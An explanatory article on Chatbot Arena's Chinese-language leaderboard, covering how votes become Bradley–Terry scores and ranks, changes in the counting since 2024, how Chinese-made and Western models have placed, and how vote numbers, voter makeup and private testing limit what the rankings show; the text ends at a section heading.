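# Chatbot Arena's Chinese-language leaderboard and what it shows about Chinese and Western AI models

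## What is the Chinese-language leaderboard and how does it rank models?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed language models and picks the better one. The site's operators use millions of these votes to rank the models. The Chinese-language leaderboard counts only votes on prompts written in Chinese. Since April 2024, the operators have published it alongside the overall leaderboard, which pools all languages. People cite both when arguing about whether Chinese developers have caught up with American ones, and writers often quote a model's rank on one leaderboard as if it were its rank on the other.

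LMSYS, a research collective that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. The first table, in LMSYS's launch post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered about a week of votes and had LMSYS's own Vicuna-13b at the top. In September 2024 LMSYS (2024) moved the project to a separate site under the name LMArena. When the team set up a company the following year, Arena promised that the leaderboard would never favour any provider. Arena dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company makes money by offering evaluations to businesses, developers and the labs that build the models.

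### Votes and scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how each comparison, called a "battle", works. Users type whatever they like, in any language, and two unnamed models answer. The user can continue the conversation for a few more turns before voting for one model or choosing "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Votes in the site's Side by Side mode, where users pick the models by name, do not count. The operators also discard conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker, because a user who knows which model is answering no longer votes blind.

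A vote records a preference, and nobody checks whether the preferred answer was correct, though Chiang and colleagues found that voters mostly agreed with expert raters.

The ranking rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Every chatbot gets a single number, its Arena score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one chatbot beats the other:

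P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the two models' scores. If one model scores 1,350 and its rival scores 1,300, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, and 1/1.75 is about 0.57, so the higher-scoring model should win about 57 of every 100 battles. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, a 100-point lead gives the leader a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance.

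Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400, which gives the same curve on a different scale. The 400 is a convention from chess's Elo rating system, which the site used at first. An Elo rating changes after every game and so depends on the order of play, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together. The team switched to Bradley–Terry because it gives better statistical estimates, but the column heading "Arena Elo" remained for a while. A battle counts as 0 or 1 depending on the winner, and the method also accepts values in between, so ties need no special treatment.

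The formula uses only the gap between two models' scores, so a score such as 1,350 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Arena (2025) fixes one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 as a reference point and measures all the others from there.

Every score is also an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the site shows a 95% confidence interval with it. In 2024 the operators calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant drawing a random sample of the votes, with repeats allowed, and refitting the scores many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results, and it is wider for models with few votes.

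### How the Chinese category works

The Chinese category dates from the second week of April 2024. Lisa Dunlap, a member of the team (username lisabdunlap), added it in *per_task_results*, a revision of the leaderboard's code with an update stamp of 11 April, along with rankings for English, French, coding and long queries. The new categories reached the public almost at once. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) cited the long-query ranking on 12 April, and ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* cited the English ranking as of 13 April. The newsletter Interconnects listed the Chinese category as "Chinese (low N)" to warn that it had few votes. Chinese had made up about 5% of conversations that January.

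A battle counts towards the Chinese leaderboard if its prompt is in Chinese. Li, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that they tag each prompt's language with Polyglot, an open-source language tool, and then recompute the scores using only the battles with the right tag. The voter's nationality and location don't matter, so a student in Toronto who writes in Chinese votes in the Chinese category. Polyglot uses a detector called cld2, which can recognise up to 165 languages, according to Polyglot's *Language Detection*. It could easily mislabel a prompt that mixes two languages, such as a Chinese request with a page of English to translate.

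The overall and Chinese scores are fitted separately, so a model with 1,350 overall and 1,330 in the Chinese category has not necessarily done worse in Chinese. It is safer to compare the model's lead over the same rival in both tables. The order of models does change from language to language, and Li and colleagues found that the Chinese ranking most resembled the Japanese one.

To appear in the Chinese table under the April 2024 code, a model needed more than 2,000 battles overall and more than 500 in Chinese. Its rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay wholly above its own:

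rank(m) = 1 + the number of models whose lower bound is higher than m's upper bound

Three invented models show how this plays out, first with intervals of 20 points either side and then with intervals of 10.

| Model | Score | Interval (±20) | Rank | Interval (±10) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,250 | 1,230–1,270 | 1 | 1,240–1,260 | 1 |
| B | 1,225 | 1,205–1,245 | 1 | 1,215–1,235 | 2 |
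| C | 1,195 | 1,175–1,215 | 2 | 1,185–1,205 | 3 |

The two cases have the same scores and differ only in the number of votes. Halving an interval takes roughly four times as many votes. With wide intervals, A and B share first place although B trails by 25 points, and C comes second although two models have higher scores. In a category with few votes, ranking first may therefore mean little more than that no other model scored clearly higher.

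Chiang and colleagues designed the ranking rule so that a model's listed rank would rarely be worse than its true rank. The rule does not similarly limit how often a listed rank is better than the true one. Strictly, even the first guarantee requires confidence intervals that hold for all models at once, but the April 2024 code used a separate interval for each model.

A "Delta" column beside the rank showed how many places a model had gained or lost relative to the overall leaderboard. To calculate it, the code ranked the models overall again, leaving out any without enough Chinese votes. The Delta could therefore differ from the difference between a model's published ranks on the two leaderboards.

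Arena has since stopped using shared ranks. Each model now has a "raw rank", which is its position by score, and a "rank spread", which is the range from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow. Two models that would have tied for first in 2024 are now listed first and second, so readers who ignore the rank spread will see the first as the sole winner.

### Changes in the counting since 2024

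Ranks from different years are hard to compare for other reasons too, because the operators have kept changing which votes count and how.

They first dealt with repeated prompts, since many new users typed "hello" or its equivalent and voted on the replies. In May 2024, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, limited each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, to 25 occurrences, which removed about 8.6% of all votes. A stronger filter introduced in July 2025 removes around 10% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, and a companion filter drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity.

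Style control altered what the score measures. Voters tend to like long answers with tidy formatting, so a model can climb by writing more. LMSYS (2024) introduced the adjustment on 28 August 2024 as an option that readers could switch on. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works: they add the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry regression, as if style were a competitor with a score of its own. The features are length, headers, bold text and lists. For length the measure is

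(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

with length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 differ by 0.33. The regression then credits to style whatever share of the wins goes along with style, and what remains is the model's adjusted score.

Length mattered far more than formatting. With the adjustment on, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models on the overall leaderboard, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are long because they set out their reasoning, and that the regression cannot separate this length from padding, so it may take away credit that a model deserves. Style control had become the standard setting by 26 August 2025, when Arena made an exception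 for its leaderboard of search-enabled models. A rank in the Chinese category from 2024 or 2025 is ambiguous unless the writer notes whether style control was on.

On 27 May 2025, Arena launched a new interface that lets users ask a follow-up question after voting. A new pair of models answers it, with the winning reply from the previous round as context. In Arena's data from that spring and summer, about 30% of votes came from second or later rounds. Counting these votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

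On 23 July 2025 Arena began calculating its confidence intervals with a direct formula instead of bootstrapping, which made almost no difference. It also began giving more weight to battles between models that seldom meet, which widened the intervals and produced more ties, especially where each model has few votes. Arena's example was its leaderboard for image understanding, but the same reasoning applies to a language with a minority of the votes. Two weeks later the published vote totals rose because Arena had started to include battles against retired models. Those battles had always counted towards the scores, so a jump in a model's total around that date does not mean a rush of new voters.

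On 17 September 2025, LMArena added a filter that removes the votes of users with statistically anomalous patterns, such as people who seem to click at random. The next day it added a "preliminary" tag, which stays on a score until enough people have voted on the model after its public release. Before then, developers can test several versions of a model on the site under codenames and choose one to release. If they choose the version with the best score, luck has probably inflated that score. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of this practice, LMArena estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it fades as new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes for a first listing, down from 2,000 in April 2024.

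In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model of their choice, into battles between two random models. It started counting the resulting votes on 12 May and added those from March to May retroactively over the following month, so a model's score could shift slightly in early June because of votes cast in the spring. These votes come from conversations already under way, which have longer and harder prompts and more coding than ordinary battles. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for each bias by adding a term to its regression, as it does for style.

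## How have Chinese-made and Western-made models placed on Chinese prompts?

Chinese-made models have usually ranked a few places higher in the Chinese category than on the overall leaderboard. In May 2024 and again in May 2025, a Chinese-made model that was seventh overall came first or tied for first in Chinese. Western-made models have also led the category. OpenAI's GPT-4o shared first place in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was first that August.

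| Date | Model | Developer | Chinese rank | Overall rank | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 1st, shared | 1st | 1,287 |
| 20 May 2024 | Yi-Large | 01.AI (China) | 1st, shared | 7th | about 1,240 |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (0801) | Google (US) | 1st | 1st | – |
| 16 October 2024 | Yi-Lightning | 01.AI (China) | 2nd | 6th, shared | 1,287 |
| May 2025 | Hunyuan-TurboS | Tencent (China) | 1st | 7th | 1,356 |

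All of these ranks follow the old rule, which allowed shared places. The scores are from the overall leaderboard.

### From Qwen 1.5 to Hunyuan-TurboS

When the Chinese category opened in April 2024, it lacked many of the best Chinese-made models. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Auto-Arena* that Chatbot Arena had no proprietary Chinese models. The Chinese-made models with plenty of votes were ones that anyone could download, such as Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, 01.AI's Yi-34B and DeepSeek's 67B model.

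Zhao and colleagues ran tournaments in English and Chinese with AI judges in place of human voters. One language model writes the questions. Two others answer them, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions. A committee of the five top-ranked models then discusses the exchange and votes on a winner. The committee excludes the two contestants and any model from the same families. For the Chinese tournament, the researchers only had to translate the instructions. They entered seven models from Chatbot Arena and added four from Chinese companies: GLM, SenseChat, MiniMax and Wenxin.

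Models whose developers advertised their Chinese, Qwen 1.5 among them, scored higher in the Chinese tournament than in the English one. This is easy to mistake for a result from Chatbot Arena's Chinese category, because Zhao and colleagues compare their tournament with that category in the same passage. The two rankings did agree closely. For the seven models in both, the correlation was 92.86%. The usual formula for rank correlation is

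1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With n = 7, a correlation of 0.9286 means the squared differences add up to 4. If there were no ties, two pairs of neighbours must have swapped places.

Two things weaken the finding on Qwen. Its higher score in Chinese could partly reflect weaker opponents, because a model's score depends on which models it faces, and the Chinese tournament had 11 models while the English one had 15. Several of the researchers also worked at DAMO Academy, a research arm of Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

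The first known rankings by human voters on Chinese prompts date from 20 May 2024, a week after GPT-4o came out. 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, had just entered its model Yi-Large. According to the NewBeeNLP blog post *How LMSYS Chatbot Arena Ranks Yi‑Large Among Global LLMs*, Yi-Large ranked seventh overall, the highest of the Chinese-made models, and tied with GPT-4o for first place in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4 came next.

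If Qwen-Max and GLM-4 really came straight after the tied leaders in Chinese, they ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, three of the strongest Western-made models of the time. Those three had overall scores of about 1,240, level with Yi-Large, while Qwen-Max and GLM-4 ranked below Yi-Large overall.

However, this is a second-hand account with rounded scores. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *yi large*, confirms that Yi-Large did well in Chinese on the LMSYS leaderboard but gives no rank. NewBeeNLP also reports two overall ranks for Yi-Large: seventh in the main table, and joint fourth after LMSYS filtered out repeated prompts. Its Chinese rank was therefore six places higher than the first and three places higher than the second.

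In August 2024, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, labelled 0801, ranked first both in the Chinese category and on the overall leaderboard.

01.AI's next model, Yi-Lightning, appeared on 16 October 2024. 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) puts it second in Chinese and sixth overall, level with Grok-2 from Elon Musk's xAI. Its overall score of 1,287 was only two points above that of the May version of GPT-4o, so by the Arena formula it should win 50.3% of battles between the two. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reported Lee's claim that Chinese models were five months behind, which was based on the overall rank, not the Chinese one. In Chinese, 01.AI had slipped from a share of first place to second, even though Yi-Lightning scored far higher overall than Yi-Large had.

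01.AI noticed that Yi-Lightning did better with Arena's voters than on academic benchmarks, and thought its focus on practical use over benchmark scores was the likely reason.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025, but neither has a known rank in the Chinese category from that time. The next known placing is from Tencent, the company behind WeChat, which reported in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) that its model of that name ranked first in Chinese and seventh overall, with an overall score of 1,356 points. Just below it overall were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 1,352 points and OpenAI's o4-mini with 1,345. At those scores, Hunyuan-TurboS should beat o4-mini in about 52 of 100 battles.

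### Is the advantage specific to Chinese?

Yi-Large and Hunyuan-TurboS each ranked six places higher on Chinese prompts than they did overall, and Yi-Lightning ranked four places higher. All three also beat their overall rank in categories that have nothing to do with Chinese, so their gains may not be due only to Chinese developers training on more and better Chinese text.

| Model | Overall | Chinese | Other categories |
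|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Large | 7th | 1st, shared | 2nd in coding, hard prompts and longer queries |
| Yi-Lightning | 6th | 2nd | 2nd to 4th in maths, coding and hard prompts |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 7th | 1st | 1st in French and Spanish; top 5 in hard prompts, creative writing and longer queries |

Much of what helped Yi-Large and Hunyuan-TurboS rise in the Chinese rankings was not specific to Chinese. Yi-Large rose six places in Chinese, but it also rose five in coding. NVIDIA lists Spanish, Japanese, German and French alongside Chinese as languages in which it did well. Hunyuan-TurboS rose as far in French and Spanish as in Chinese, though its Shenzhen-based developer has no obvious home advantage in French.

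The ranking rule probably explains part of this, since more models share the top places in a category with fewer votes. Zhao and colleagues put the Chinese share of all votes at 10.36%. A model with that share of its votes in Chinese has a confidence interval about three times as wide there as overall, so ±8 points overall would become about ±25 in Chinese. Yi-Large was about 47 points behind GPT-4o overall, and two models that far apart would tie if both had intervals of ±25. The ranking rule could therefore have given Yi-Large its shared first place in Chinese even if it trailed GPT-4o by the same 47 points there.

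The placings of Yi-Lightning and Hunyuan-TurboS come from their own developers, who had good reason to mention the categories where their models did best. A developer would be unlikely to mention in its technical report that its model dropped three places on Chinese prompts, so the average gain across all Chinese-made models may well be smaller than four to six places.

A gain of several places can also reflect a very small gain in quality, because the leading models often have similar scores. In October 2025, for example, the first ten entries on the overall leaderboard in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* were within 17 points of each other, so the top model should beat the tenth in only about 52 of 100 battles. In May 2024, GPT-4o had a larger lead of 47 points over Yi-Large and should have beaten it in about 57 of 100.

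Chinese-made models have also ranked high in French, so a Chinese-made model at the top of the Chinese category is weak evidence of a home advantage. On 21 December 2025, four of the first nine models in the French category of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) were Chinese-made. A model from the Chinese search company Baidu was first with 1,503 points, one more than a Google model. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) was fourth, and the other two were Alibaba's. Mistral, which is based in Paris, was fifth. The Baidu model had only 179 French votes and an interval of ±47, so its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

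Two results still suggest that Chinese-made models have an advantage on Chinese prompts. Behind the leaders in May 2024, Qwen-Max and GLM-4 apparently overtook three Western-made rivals, and Qwen 1.5 had higher scores in the AI-judged tournament. It would also be surprising if training on a great deal of Chinese text made no difference. The two results do not establish how large the difference is. Measuring it would require comparing a Chinese-made model's lead over the same Western rival in Chinese, in French and overall, using scores instead of ranks.

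### Some of these placings might look worse today

By October 2025, several of the close results from 2024 and early 2025 had reversed on the overall leaderboard. At Yi-Lightning's launch, TMTPost reported that it was ahead of both the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later, LMArena ranked GPT-4o 71st, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72nd and Yi-Lightning 85th. Hunyuan-TurboS was 11 points ahead of o4-mini in May 2025, but in October its April version ranked 46th, nine places below o4-mini.

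New models normally push old ones down the leaderboard, but they do not change the order of the old ones. The two Western-made models in the first comparison are fixed, dated versions, so the change in order did not come from improvements to them. The most likely cause is style control, which was the standard setting by October 2025. Additional votes may also have contributed, since the original gaps were small.

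If style control affects votes on Chinese prompts as it affects the overall leaderboard, Yi-Lightning would probably rank lower than second and Hunyuan-TurboS lower than first with today's settings. The effect could differ in Chinese, because voters may prefer different lengths and layouts.

### The record since May 2025

The latest placing in the Chinese category known here is Hunyuan-TurboS's first place in May 2025. Later placings are in the full history of Arena's leaderboards, which Arena released in 2026 as a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each entry has a category and a publication date, and the text rankings come in two versions, with and without style control. A recent model's Chinese rank can be looked up there and is best quoted with its date and version.

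For the Chinese-made models that came after Hunyuan-TurboS, the overall leaderboard gives a rough idea of how strong the contenders were. These are the overall ranks of some of them, together with several older models, in October 2025:

| Model | Developer | Overall rank, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | Alibaba | 3rd |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 9th |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 11th |
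| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11th |
| DeepSeek R1 (original) | DeepSeek | 33rd |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (April version) | Tencent | 46th |
| DeepSeek V3 (original) | DeepSeek | 62nd |

Qwen3-Max-Preview had 1,434 points from 18,121 votes in the overall table. All nine models above it were Western-made, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but ten of the twelve models that shared 11th place were Chinese-made. Small differences between languages can reorder models this close together, so the Chinese table from the same day may have looked quite different. If Qwen3-Max-Preview had gained as many places as the three earlier models did, it would have been first in Chinese, but that is only an extrapolation.

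None of the models in the Chinese-prompt rankings up to May 2025 is a current flagship, so a claim about who leads on Chinese prompts in late 2026 needs newer rankings. According to Arena, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and previews of Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 and Tencent's Hunyuan Hy3 joined the text leaderboard in April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max followed on 2 August and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 19 August. The Western-made Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 joined in September.

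## How much do the voters and the number of votes limit the ranking?

Only a small share of Chatbot Arena's votes are on Chinese prompts, so scores in the Chinese category are less precise than overall scores. For a model with about 27,000 votes overall, the Chinese score is probably uncertain by 15 to 20 points either way, and the leading models' scores often differ by less than that. More votes would reduce this uncertainty, but readers still wouldn't know who the voters are. Arena does not publish where its Chinese-language voters live.

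### How many votes are in Chinese?

The Chinese share was 5% in January 2024 according to LMSYS, and 10.36% in the version of the data that Zhao and colleagues used. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports monthly shares of between 5% and 7% in 2023, rising to 16.4% in March 2024 and falling back to 6.2% by January 2025. The paper connects the peak with the launch of the Chinese leaderboard, but that launch came some weeks later, in April. Russian had the larger share by the end of this period, with 15.7% of prompts in December 2024.

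The 6.2% is the latest figure, but it comes from a smaller sample than the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues had public data up to August 2024, and after that only battles involving models from Cohere, the Canadian developer where several of them worked. Users cannot choose the models in a battle, so the mix of languages should be much the same for other developers' models. The 140,000 conversations that Arena released from April to July 2025, along with an analysis of their languages, could provide a newer share.

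A model collects votes only while it is active on the site, so the monthly share of votes on Chinese prompts matters more for its Chinese score than the all-time share. A model that joined in March 2024 would have received about 16 of its first 100 votes on Chinese prompts, and one that joined in January 2025 would have received about 6.

### How precise are the Chinese scores?

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of an Arena score, where *n* is the model's number of votes:

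standard error = 347.4 / √n

The margin of error follows from the Bradley–Terry model. When two models are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning a battle, and each battle adds 0.25 units of statistical information about the difference in their strength, measured in log-odds. After *n* battles, the standard error is therefore 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 Arena points, so the standard error is about 347.4/√n points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about ±681/√n points.

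If a model has 27,000 votes and 10% of them are on Chinese prompts, its Chinese score is based on 2,700 votes. The formula gives ±4 points for its overall score and ±13 for its Chinese score.

Published intervals are a little wider than this. The formula assumes that all opponents are equally strong and that their scores are known exactly, and neither is true. In the French category of December 2025, LMArena listed a model with 2,850 votes at ±16 and one with 2,514 at ±17, so ±16 or ±17 is a better estimate for 2,700 Chinese votes. The table repeats the calculation for each known Chinese share, using a model with 27,000 votes overall.

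| Chinese share | Chinese votes | Interval by formula | Interval of French-category models with similar vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (January 2024) | 1,350 | ±19 | ±19 to ±21 |
| 6.2% (January 2025) | 1,674 | ±17 | ±18 to ±19 |
| 10.36% (Zhao and colleagues) | 2,797 | ±13 | ±16 |
| 16.4% (March 2024) | 4,428 | ±10 | – |

If two models' scores are each uncertain by ±18 points, the gap between them is uncertain by about ±25 points (√2 × 18). A model with a 25-point lead would be expected to win about 54 of 100 battles. The top ten models on the overall leaderboard of October 2025 were within 17 points of each other, so if the gaps were similar in Chinese, the Chinese leaderboard could not have separated the first model from the tenth.

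New models, usually the ones people want to know about, are the hardest to rank. In the French category, the rank spreads of 27 models included first place. One of them, an OpenAI model listed 38th, had 121 votes and could have been anywhere from 1st to 86th. Two Google models with 1,111 votes each had intervals of ±21, less than half the ±47 of Baidu's first-placed model.

The intervals in the Chinese category are probably narrower than this, because French had less than 2% of conversations in January 2024. With three times as many votes, ±47 would shrink to about ±27. But a model with just the 1,000 votes needed for a first listing would have only about 62 in Chinese, at the January 2025 share, and an interval of roughly ±86.

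Small categories also have few direct comparisons between models. The 178 models in the French table form 15,753 possible pairs, and the category had 52,096 votes, an average of about three per pair. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the missing comparisons from shared opponents, which works as long as there are enough links between models. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The method recovered the correct order when any two models could be paired, but put four of the seven in the wrong place when the pairings were restricted.

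### Who votes in Chinese?

Anyone can use Chatbot Arena for free. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 243,000 votes, an average of 2.7 each. If Chinese-language voters were as active as the rest, about 4,500 people had cast the roughly 12,000 votes on Chinese prompts.

The people who cast the Chinese-language votes could have been in Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong, Singapore or Vancouver. Arena does not publish a breakdown of these votes by location, or anything about the voters' ages, jobs or first languages. There is also no good public evidence on how easily people in mainland China can reach the site or how many of them vote.

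The released data does not show which countries the voters were in. LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, which covers 33,000 conversations from 2023, includes an anonymised user ID, a language tag and a timestamp for each conversation, but no country. LMSYS counted users by IP address, so the operators could probably produce a rough breakdown by country.

Outsiders could get a rough idea of where voters come from by counting the prompts in simplified and traditional characters in the released conversations. People in mainland China and Singapore mostly write simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write traditional ones. The count would not distinguish people living in mainland China from those who have moved abroad.

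Where voters live could affect the ranking. Someone in Chengdu might ask about local tax rules or the university entrance exam, and a model trained on mainland websites should answer those questions well. A voter in Taipei might mark the same model down for using mainland vocabulary or refusing a political question. The ranking could therefore change with the mix of voters, even if the models stayed the same.

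The ranking also depends on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues say Chatbot Arena's users lean towards developers, which they think leads to too many puzzles and maths problems. They cite a sample of 33,000 questions in which dozens were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. These observations cover the whole site, and Chinese-language voters may ask different questions.

A ranking based on fewer votes is also easier to manipulate. If a model had 1,674 Chinese votes against equally strong opponents, about 50 extra wins would raise its Chinese score by 10 points. The same rise in an overall score based on 27,000 votes would take about 800 extra wins. Chatbot Arena has protections against this, including bot detection and limits on votes per IP address, and a dishonest voter would first have to identify the anonymous models. Singh and colleagues cite other research in which attackers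 did this cheaply.

### FlagEval-Arena's voters in China

The best available comparison is FlagEval-Arena, a similar voting site that the Beijing Academy of AI opened in late September 2024. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that tests language models, had already started a voting site in China in 2023, and OpenCompass had started CompassArena there earlier in 2024. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, describe those earlier sites as aimed more at technical users. Zheng and colleagues wanted ordinary people to vote, so they advertised on WeChat and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. By 2025 the site had tens of thousands of valid votes.

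The site's basic design is the same as Chatbot Arena's, but voters can also say whether an answer is "better" or "much better". In the ranking, "better" counts as 0.75 of a win and "much better" as a full win. The site works on phones and offers newcomers a random choice of ready-made prompts.

In a hand-labelled sample of about 2,000 prompts, 68% were requests for information, 13% were writing tasks, 8% involved programming and fewer than 2% were maths problems. The ready-made prompts may have influenced these figures. Zheng and colleagues think such everyday questions make it harder to tell the strongest models apart, because most of those models can answer them well.

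On FlagEval-Arena, "tie" and "both bad" made up 15% of votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to FlagEval-Arena's extra voting options, which let people express a slight preference.

Formatting seemed to matter much more than on Chatbot Arena. These are the weights that the style-control regression gave to each feature:

| Feature | Chatbot Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
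|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Headers | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

If Chatbot Arena's Chinese-language voters react the same way, style control would change the Chinese ranking more than the overall one. But Zheng and colleagues noticed that models that formatted their answers well often gave more thorough answers too, so voters may not have been rewarding the formatting itself.

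In March 2025, six of FlagEval-Arena's top ten language models were Chinese-made. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score, 1,149, but it shared first place with ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Nanbeige2-Turbo and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus. With style control on, GLM-4-Plus and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo shared first place instead. Without style control, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 55 points behind GLM-4-Plus, so GPT-4o should have won about 42 of 100 battles between them.

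None of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models made the top ten, although they were among the strongest in English. Zheng and colleagues report the same result in Chatbot Arena's Chinese category, so the two groups of voters agreed on at least that point.

The results do not show how much having voters in China affected the ranking, because the interface, prompts and models also differed. Most of the models entered were Chinese, which alone would put more Chinese models in the top ten. The team also left out some very recent models because their scores were still too uncertain.

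Here too, the team had trouble finding enough voters, because traffic fell as people settled on their favourite chatbots. It responded by adding a mode in which a user rates several models at once. Rating five models produces ten pairwise comparisons, but these carry less information than ten separate votes because they all come from one person and one prompt.

### Private testing and unequal data

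Even a large, representative group of voters would produce a misleading ranking if some developers could choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues made this criticism in April 2025, after examining records of 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They began investigating because an open model from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, seemed to appear in too few battles.

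To find unreleased models, researchers for "The Leaderboard Illusion" collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They also found one from Alibaba and one from the Chinese start-up StepFun. DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu had public models in the sample but no identified private ones. The researchers could not identify the makers of 14 private models. Their search also ended before Hunyuan-TurboS took first place in Chinese, so it cannot show whether Tencent tested several versions of that model.

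Testing many versions of a model helps partly through luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Their simulations used versions that differed in quality and produced much bigger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for these gains, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

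If a developer tests 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, luck alone makes the best score about 18 points too high by the paper's approximation. That approximation is an overestimate, and the exact average for 50 normally distributed scores is about 14 points, close to the 11 that LMArena estimated in its reply. Most of the larger simulated gains therefore come from real differences between versions. Choosing the version voters like best is an advantage over a developer who tests only one, but it isn't a measurement error.

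Luck affects Chinese scores more than overall scores because fewer votes are in Chinese. If a developer tested 10 identical versions of a model with 3,000 votes each, the best overall score would be about 10 points too high on average. If 6.2% of those votes were in Chinese, each version would have only 186 Chinese votes, and the best Chinese score would be about 39 points too high. A developer who chose a version by its Chinese score could therefore start with a large false lead, which would shrink as new votes came in.

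Singh and colleagues also found that some developers' models appeared in far more battles than others, which narrows the confidence intervals on those models' scores and gives their developers more user prompts to learn from. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. One OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of battles on its busiest day in the sample. The highest figures for Chinese developers were 15% for Alibaba, 13% for DeepSeek, 10% for Tencent, 7% for Zhipu and 6% for StepFun. These figures are rough because each comes from 100 to 200 battles on a single day.

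To test how much Chatbot Arena data helps a developer, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. An AI judge compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time. The version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time but scored slightly lower than the first on MMLU, a general knowledge test. All 500 prompts were in English, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would gain on Chinese prompts.

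Singh and colleagues also complained about retired models, counting 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts and old opponents. Retirement affected open-weight models somewhat more often than proprietary ones (88% against 80%), which matters for the many Chinese developers who release their models openly.

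In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions before release. It later added the "preliminary" tag, and it now directs readers to a public list of retired models in its changelog. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to limit private versions, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score. Arena is not known to have adopted either proposal.

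## What does the ranking say about the gap between US and Chinese AI?

Almost everyone who uses Chatbot Arena to measure the gap between US and Chinese AI uses the overall leaderboard, not the Chinese category. On 23 November 2026, the best Chinese-made model on the overall leaderboard was 39 points behind the leader, so the leader should win about 56 of 100 battles between them. The best Chinese-made models were much further behind on most tests of difficult science, coding and agent tasks (those in which a model works through many steps on its own).

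### Who has cited which leaderboard?

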